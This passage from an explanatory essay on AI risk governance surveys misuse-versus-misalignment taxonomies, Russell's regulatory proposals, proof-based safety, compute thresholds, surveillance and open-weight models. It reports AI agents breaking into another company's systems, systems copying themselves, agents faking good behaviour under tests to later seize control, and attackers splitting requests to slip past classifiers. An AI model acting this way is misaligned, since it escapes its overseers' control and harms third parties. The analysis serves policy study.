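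Shah and colleagues distinguish bad users from bad systems because the defences differ. A developer can guard against a bad user by training the model to refuse harmful requests, restricting who has access and watching for suspicious requests. To guard against a bad system, the developer has to treat the model like an employee who may be untrustworthy and limit what it can reach. The two threats can also combine, for example if a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help copy it out of the developer's computers.

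Both definitions depend on what the developer wants. That makes sense for a company that sells access to its models, but it leaves out developers who build a system to do harm. The table applies both definitions, and Critch and Russell's scheme, to the cases in this section.

| Case | Critch and Russell | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Evil builds a machine and it obeys him | Criminal weaponization | Neither misuse nor misalignment |
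| Dr. Evil builds a machine and loses control of it | Criminal weaponization | Misalignment |
| GTG-1002 uses Claude to spy | State weaponization, if the spies count as its creators | Misuse |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | "Bigger than expected" | Misalignment |
| A government builds a system to watch its opponents | State weaponization | Neither misuse nor misalignment |

When Dr. Evil's machine obeys him, it acts against the wishes of his victims but not of its developer, so neither of Shah and colleagues' definitions covers it. The same is true of the government that watches its opponents. The defences against misuse that Shah and colleagues propose would not help in either case, because the developer has to be willing to put them in place.

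Critch and Russell's scheme depends on who created the technology, which makes GTG-1002 hard to classify. Anthropic made Claude and meant no harm, but the spies built the software that directed it. The Hugging Face incident is closest to the scheme's category for AI that has a larger effect than its makers expected, which includes laboratory leaks. However, the damage was far below the scale Critch and Russell had in mind.

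In his 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks sorts AI risks into categories that don't depend on the developer's wishes. His malicious use category includes the concentration of power, which could cover a repressive government, and the deliberate release of AI agents, which could cover Dr. Evil. His other categories are competition between developers, failures inside organisations, and rogue AI.

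The Hugging Face incident belongs in at least two of these. The agents went rogue in pursuit of a score, and OpenAI also failed as an organisation. One of its teams had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and the leaders who dealt with the outage in July didn't know what that meant.

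## How did Russell propose to police unsafe systems?

Rules for AI developers work only on those willing to follow them, so somebody has to find the rest. Russell (pp. 251–254) would give honest developers approved designs and have their products checked before release. He would have governments pursue everyone else through a campaign modelled on the fight against cybercrime. All of these remedies depend on somebody noticing a dangerous system, and they differ mainly in who has to notice it and when.

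### Approved designs

Russell admits that in 2019 he had nothing a government could put into law. A rule such as "AI systems must be safe and controllable" would carry no weight (p. 251), because those words had no precise meaning and engineers had no accepted way to satisfy them. His plan therefore starts a few years later, after researchers have shown that provably beneficial AI works in mathematics and in useful products, such as an assistant people can trust with their credit cards.

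Regulators could then publish design templates (p. 252) that each kind of application must follow before anyone may sell it or connect it to the internet. Russell compares this to the tests apps must pass before Apple or Google will sell them. A company could submit a new template along with a proof that the design was safe and controllable. Russell also proposes a way to report problems and update faulty systems, professional codes of conduct, and university courses that teach the relevant theorems.

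The main check happens before release. The developer does most of the work, because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one, so a regulator with a modest staff could keep up with large companies. After release, users report problems that the proof did not cover. Codes of conduct depend on colleagues, who may be the first to see that a project is cutting corners.

Russell expected resistance. Drug companies have to show that a product is safe and works before they can sell it, whereas he described the software industry's rules as "the empty set". He hoped it would not take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to change this. In his 2022 essay, Russell argued that companies had reason to want strict standards early because one bad failure would damage whole industries. He also wrote that researchers have to agree on the templates first, so that politicians have something concrete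 to legislate.

American law is another obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) supports requiring government approval for dangerous AI and keeping some research secret. Approval rules would be constrained by the limits on how US agencies make regulations. Secrecy would face the constitutional presumption against prior restraint, or blocking publication in advance. The government would have to convince a court that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, which would be hard to show for a design that might become dangerous only in a few years.

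### What would a proof show?

Russell later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which sets out what a developer would have to prove. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes how the system's actions affect everything around it. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in that modelled world, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

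Suppose a software agent pays a company's bills. The specification might require that the chance of its paying an unapproved supplier stays below one in a million per year. The world model would describe the company's accounts and what outsiders might do, such as sending false invoices. If the model didn't include criminals bribing an employee to approve a fake supplier, a company defrauded that way would lose its money despite a valid proof. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to cover every relevant effect and, where it must simplify, to overstate the danger.

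They argue that tests alone can't give this kind of assurance. One of their examples is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. A company might conclude that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles, but a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without a failure. The company would need about three million trouble-free miles to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

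Bad actors make the problem worse because they look for the conditions that testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its precautions within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

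A proof could also protect people from the system's owner if the specification covers harm to them, but a police state could write a specification that protects the police. Dalrymple and colleagues say only that society should ideally decide on the specification by collective deliberation. They also say that solving the technical problem isn't enough unless the whole world adopts the solution, and they mostly leave the politics of adoption to others.

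### Recalls and kill switches

Four years after the book, the proofs that Russell's templates need still did not exist. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, conceded that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would ban only the systems that threaten humanity's existence, so he proposed rules about how systems behave. If a system copied itself, broke into other computers, defamed real people or helped terrorists make biological weapons, its provider would have to take it off the market and might also pay a fine.

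He also wanted governments to license providers and to register hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He argued that this need not be onerous, since a US restaurant needs about ten permits and around 50,000 new restaurants still open every year. A new agency would run the system, and an international body would coordinate with other countries.

Russell meant the recall rule to give companies a reason to spend their own money on safety. He told the senators that about $10 billion a month was going into companies trying to build human-level AI, and that no government agency could match that (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*). If a product earns $100 million a month and a recall would last six months, it is worth spending up to $60 million to avoid a 10 per cent chance of one.

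Under this rule, users, victims and regulators have to notice bad behaviour after the product is on sale. That is early enough for defamation but too late for a system that has copied itself onto computers in other countries, because recalling the original does not remove the copies. Russell's answer was to require providers to build in a way to shut down a system and all its copies, and to use it when certain warning signs appear. But the provider still has to notice the signs, and in the Hugging Face incident the agents had been breaking into another company's systems for days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm.

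### Banning agents that nobody can test

Some systems may be too dangerous to release and then monitor. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science* that Russell co-wrote, is about AI agents that plan over long periods far better than people can. If people can withhold such an agent's reward, it has a reason to take control away from them, much as a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch. A sufficiently capable agent would also have a reason to behave well during any test, since it would lose the chance to take control if it failed.

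*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an announcement from Russell's research centre, CHAI, describes a dilemma in testing whether an agent would escape human control. The testers have to give the agent a chance to escape. If the chance is real, the test is dangerous, and if it isn't, a clever agent may notice. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let anyone build long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

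This goes further than the book, in which a developer can sell anything that fits a template. It also moves detection to the earliest stage, when somebody is still gathering the resources. Cohen and colleagues' remedies include mandatory reporting and controls on production, according to their abstract.

The detection is feasible because training a leading model takes a lot of equipment. Suppose that a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Then

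10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 11,600 chips running for 100 days. At about a kilowatt per chip, they would use as much electricity as some 10,000 American homes. An electricity company would notice a customer like that, and so would the firm that sold the chips.

*Position* (2025), which argues for regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own, points out that a limit on training operations misses agents whose ability comes from computation while they are running. A developer could stay under the limit during training and then let the agent compute for longer when it runs. Better methods also reduce the number of operations needed, so a limit that catches today's dangerous systems may miss those built a few years later.

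### Why policing is harder than regulating

Dr. Evil, Russell's villain in the bunker, will not register his training run. Russell says this is no reason to avoid regulation, because we have laws against murder even though people often break them (p. 253). He accepts that such evasion creates a very serious policing problem. He says we were already losing to malware and cybercrime, which had over two billion victims and cost about $600 billion a year according to one report he cites, and that highly intelligent malware would be much harder to defeat.

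The comparison with murder supports having a law, but it also shows how much better the enforcement would have to be. A police force that prevented 99 per cent of murders would be a triumph. Suppose that ten groups a year try to release an AI system that could kill everyone, and that the police stop 99 per cent of them. Over ten years there are 100 attempts, and the chance that at least one gets through is

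1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If the police stop 99.9 per cent, the chance is still about 10 per cent.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who testified alongside Russell, made a similar point. According to the U.S. Senate record, he estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely, but that the risk would not fall to zero, "especially for bad actors that don't follow the rules anyways". Russell gave the senators his own example of weak enforcement, companies' automated calls to Americans who have asked not to receive them. These calls are a federal crime, and he estimated that there are hundreds of billions of them a year, possibly a trillion.

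Russell was no more hopeful in his 2022 essay, where he wrote that he was "less sanguine" about enforcement than about getting agreement on good designs, and that the record on malware gave no grounds for optimism. He mentioned that societies in two novels, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune*, solve the problem by banning all intelligent machines by law and custom. He hoped that institutions that learned to control malware might make a less drastic solution possible.

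### Good machines against bad ones

Russell discusses a proposal, which he attributes to several people including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, to use beneficial superintelligent systems to find and destroy malicious or misbehaving ones. He agrees that we should use the tools we have, but he is not reassured by a future in which people huddle in bunkers while superintelligences fight, even with some of them on our side (p. 253). He would much rather stop a malicious system before it becomes powerful.

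Russell's doubt is mostly about timing. A defensive system has to detect a hostile system that already exists and may have copied itself, and the fight could do terrible damage even if the defenders won. The defence also has to protect everything, including old hospital computers and power stations, while the attacker needs only one way in. And the good systems have to be built first and stay ahead, which nobody can guarantee.

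The defenders would also hold great power. A machine with permission to destroy other people's systems has to decide which ones are malicious, and whoever controls it could label an opposition party's computers as malicious. Bengio told the senators that research on defences should go to several non-profit laboratories in allied countries, partly because one of their governments might stop being democratic. If that happened, the other countries would still have their own defences.

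Milder forms of AI defence are less frightening. Banks already use software to spot suspicious payments and block cards without endangering anyone. Defensive AI that finds and repairs weak points in a hospital's software would make an attack harder without attacking anyone, and would need only the hospital's consent. Russell's objection does not apply to this kind of defence, although the defence would not stop a superintelligence that found a weakness first.

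### A treaty against cybercrime

Russell proposes starting with a successful international campaign against cybercrime, including an expansion of the Budapest Convention (p. 254). He thinks this could be the organisational template for preventing uncontrolled AI programs. The Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires its members to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers, damaging data and online fraud. Members must also give their police powers to preserve and seize electronic evidence, and keep a contact point open day and night for requests from other members.

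The 24-hour contact points would be useful if a dangerous program spread between countries within hours. The treaty also has a rule that looks like a ready-made ban on malicious AI. Members must criminalise making or distributing a program designed mainly for hacking, if the maker intends it to be used for a crime.

This rule would not cover most of the danger. A general-purpose model isn't designed mainly for hacking, and the spies who used Claude in 2025 chose an ordinary programming tool. Requiring proof of intent would also let off careless developers, but Russell wants to prevent people from creating uncontrolled systems "either deliberately or inadvertently". Police mostly learn of a cybercrime when a victim reports it, which works for a stolen password, but Russell wants somebody to notice an uncontrolled AI program before it has any victims.

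Expanding the treaty would also be politically difficult. Neither Russia nor China is a member, and Russia promoted a rival treaty at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted that treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024, and more than sixty states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it. Like the Budapest Convention, it does not require states to criminalise building an uncontrolled AI system.

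The UN treaty has the worldwide reach that Russell wanted, but Human Rights Watch and other organisations warned that it could help repressive governments pursue critics abroad. It requires states to help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries that includes criticising the government. A state may refuse a request it believes is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, but a friendly government could choose to comply.

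### Making it unthinkable

Russell hopes the campaign would also spread an understanding that creating uncontrolled AI is "a suicidal act comparable to creating pandemic organisms" (p. 254). If people believed this, colleagues and suppliers, who are better placed than any police force to notice a dangerous project, would report it while it was still a plan. Such reporting would also cost little and require no surveillance.

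A similar taboo on biological weapons has had mixed results. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then ran a huge secret programme for about two decades. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make anthrax before it attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995. Neither was deterred by the thought that such weapons might be suicidal. The Soviet government trusted its own precautions, and the cult expected the end of the world anyway. Russell's warning would mainly influence people who want to survive and doubt that they can stay in control.

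### Can the police find a bunker without watching everyone?

The remaining remedy is to look for hidden projects, and Russell says little about how. Police would have to learn what people are doing on private computers before those people do any harm, which is close to what the Stasi wanted to know. Russell condemns that kind of surveillance in chapter 4. In chapter 10 he asks only that we use our tools "while minimizing the impact on personal freedom" (p. 253), and he doesn't say how large an impact would be acceptable or who would decide.

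Bostrom addressed the conflict directly in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but we may someday draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from ordinary materials. If even one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be 8,000 such people, and a taboo would not stop them.

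Bostrom argues that a civilisation in this position survives only if it can reliably prevent individuals from acting, which ordinary policing can't do. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something. He deliberately gives the device an Orwellian name and acknowledges that a tyrant could misuse the system. But if the alternative is the end of civilisation, he thinks such surveillance could be worth its dangers.

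If AI is a black ball of this kind, Russell's phrase about personal freedom is inadequate, because surveillance with only a small impact on freedom would not find the bunkers. But the panopticon could itself cause a permanent disaster. A government that can stop any forbidden project can also stop any opposition, and nobody could organise to remove it. Some governments would be eager to run such a system. Russell told the senators that he had sat on a panel for the top 50 Chinese AI start-ups, and that state security was the main customer of about 40 of them.

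The disagreement is about whether a dangerous AI project is more like a kitchen bomb or a uranium plant. Training a leading model is like running the plant, because a data centre is hard to hide, but a finished model is closer to the kitchen bomb, because a file is easy to copy. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about 100 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits on a cheap portable drive. To find every copy, police would have to search a great many homes.

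### Computers that refuse unproven software

In 2023 Russell acknowledged that none of the safe designs he listed would stop bad actors from using unsafe ones, and that policing the spread of software seemed "essentially impossible". He suggested policing hardware, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Today computers run almost any program they don't recognise as malicious. Russell would reverse this, so that they ran only programs known to be safe.

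At first the computer could check for a digital signature from an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do. Later each program would carry its own proof of safety, using a technique from the 1990s called proof-carrying code. The programmer supplies a proof that the program obeys a published rule, such as never reading another program's memory, and the computer checks each step of the proof before running the program. If someone has tampered with the program, the proof no longer matches it and the computer refuses to run it.

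This proposal moves detection to the moment before a program runs, and the computer does the checking without reporting to anyone. The police would not need to know what was on Dr. Evil's computer, because the computer would not run his unsafe program. To get around this, he would have to make his own chips, which Russell told the senators would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Of Russell's proposals, this one comes closest to resolving the conflict between policing and privacy.

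Russell's proposal has serious difficulties. Requiring software to be signed gives whoever issues the signatures control over what everybody else can run. In October 2019, Apple removed from its App Store an app that Hong Kong protesters were using to track the police. Russell prefers proofs partly because they need no licensing authority. But somebody would still choose the rule that programs have to obey, and a government could choose one that excluded private messaging.

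Proofs also work much better against some dangers than others. The program that runs a language model is short and does the same arithmetic whether the model is writing a poem or a blackmail letter. The difference lies in the model's parameters and the user's request, and no one can yet state mathematically what makes a letter blackmail. Billions of existing computers would still run any program. Russell called the switch to new machines "a huge lift" and suggested that software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions that work only on those machines. A large state that makes its own chips could ignore the scheme.

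### What the law checks in late 2026

No government has adopted Russell's templates or his self-checking computers. Current laws on the most capable models require developers to examine their own work and report what they find. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model used more than 10²⁵ operations in training must normally test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers and order them to withdraw or recall a model, powers close to what Russell asked the Senate for.

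California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and the largest of them must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Russell's codes of conduct rely on colleagues to notice problems, and the law makes this easier by protecting employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

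These laws leave detection to the companies, so a developer that tests badly may honestly report that it found nothing. None of them requires a proof of safety or a licence to train a model, although the 2023 testimony called licensing and registration a prerequisite for effective regulation. They also give regulators no new way to find someone who trains a model in secret.

### Safeguards in deployed models

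Most people who want to misuse AI come up against the safeguards around a commercial model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set for a hypothetical developer. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and checks customers' identities. Separate programs called classifiers screen each request and each answer. The developer bans persistent offenders, reports the worst to the police, pays people who find ways round the safeguards, and fixes those weaknesses every 24 hours.

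The company therefore detects misuse as it happens, and sees only its own customers. To find out whether that is enough, Clymer and colleagues would pay a team of testers to get harmful answers out of the protected model and record how long each one took. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would give up rather than spend that long. Clymer and colleagues focus on novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

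Suppose that 100 novices a year consider a particular kind of attack, and that each one who persists has a 1 per cent chance of success. Without AI, the work takes two years and only one person persists, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 a year. With a model that has no safeguards, the work takes three months, 20 people persist, and the expected number rises to 0.2. If the model has safeguards that take another nine months to get round, four people persist and the expected number is 0.04. That is still 0.03 more than without AI, and the developer has to decide beforehand whether the increase is acceptable.

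The nine-month estimate may shrink to a few minutes if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes the model answer any question. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the developer keep testing after release, and fix the problem or restrict access before the risk passes the limit. Their argument also assumes that attackers are novices, but the state-sponsored group that used Claude for spying divided its work into innocent-looking requests, which are the hardest for a classifier to catch.

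### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards disappear when a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. Users then run the model on their own computers, where there is no account to ban and they can switch off any classifier. The model may still refuse some requests, but further training can remove those refusals. Bengio warned the senators that someone could retrain a published model as an online troll for a tiny fraction of the hundred million dollars it might have cost to make.

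In 2023, Bengio proposed that governments stop companies from publishing more large models, which he thought feasible because very few companies could make them. That has become harder because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since published very capable models, which an American or European law could not have prevented. Russell's rule about removing dangerous systems from the market also has no effect on a model that thousands of people have already copied, because nobody can recall it.

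Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, safeguards on closed models hold a novice back for about four months after the first closed model becomes good enough to help him with some kind of attack. He can then download an open-weight model that is nearly as good. The gap is an average across many abilities, so it may be longer or shorter for a particular attack, and many people still cannot run a model that needs expensive chips.

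Four months is enough time to prepare for some attacks. A company that learns in January that the newest models can find a certain kind of software flaw can use them to find and repair such flaws in its own software before May. Companies that make synthetic DNA could start screening their orders for dangerous sequences, though according to the testimony some were unlikely to do so. Clymer and colleagues mention the argument that open-weight models make up for their dangers by strengthening society's defences, but leave it out of their analysis. The argument is stronger for software, where defenders can use the same model to make repairs, than for surveillance. If a government downloads a model to read its citizens' messages, the citizens can do little to counter this with a copy of their own.
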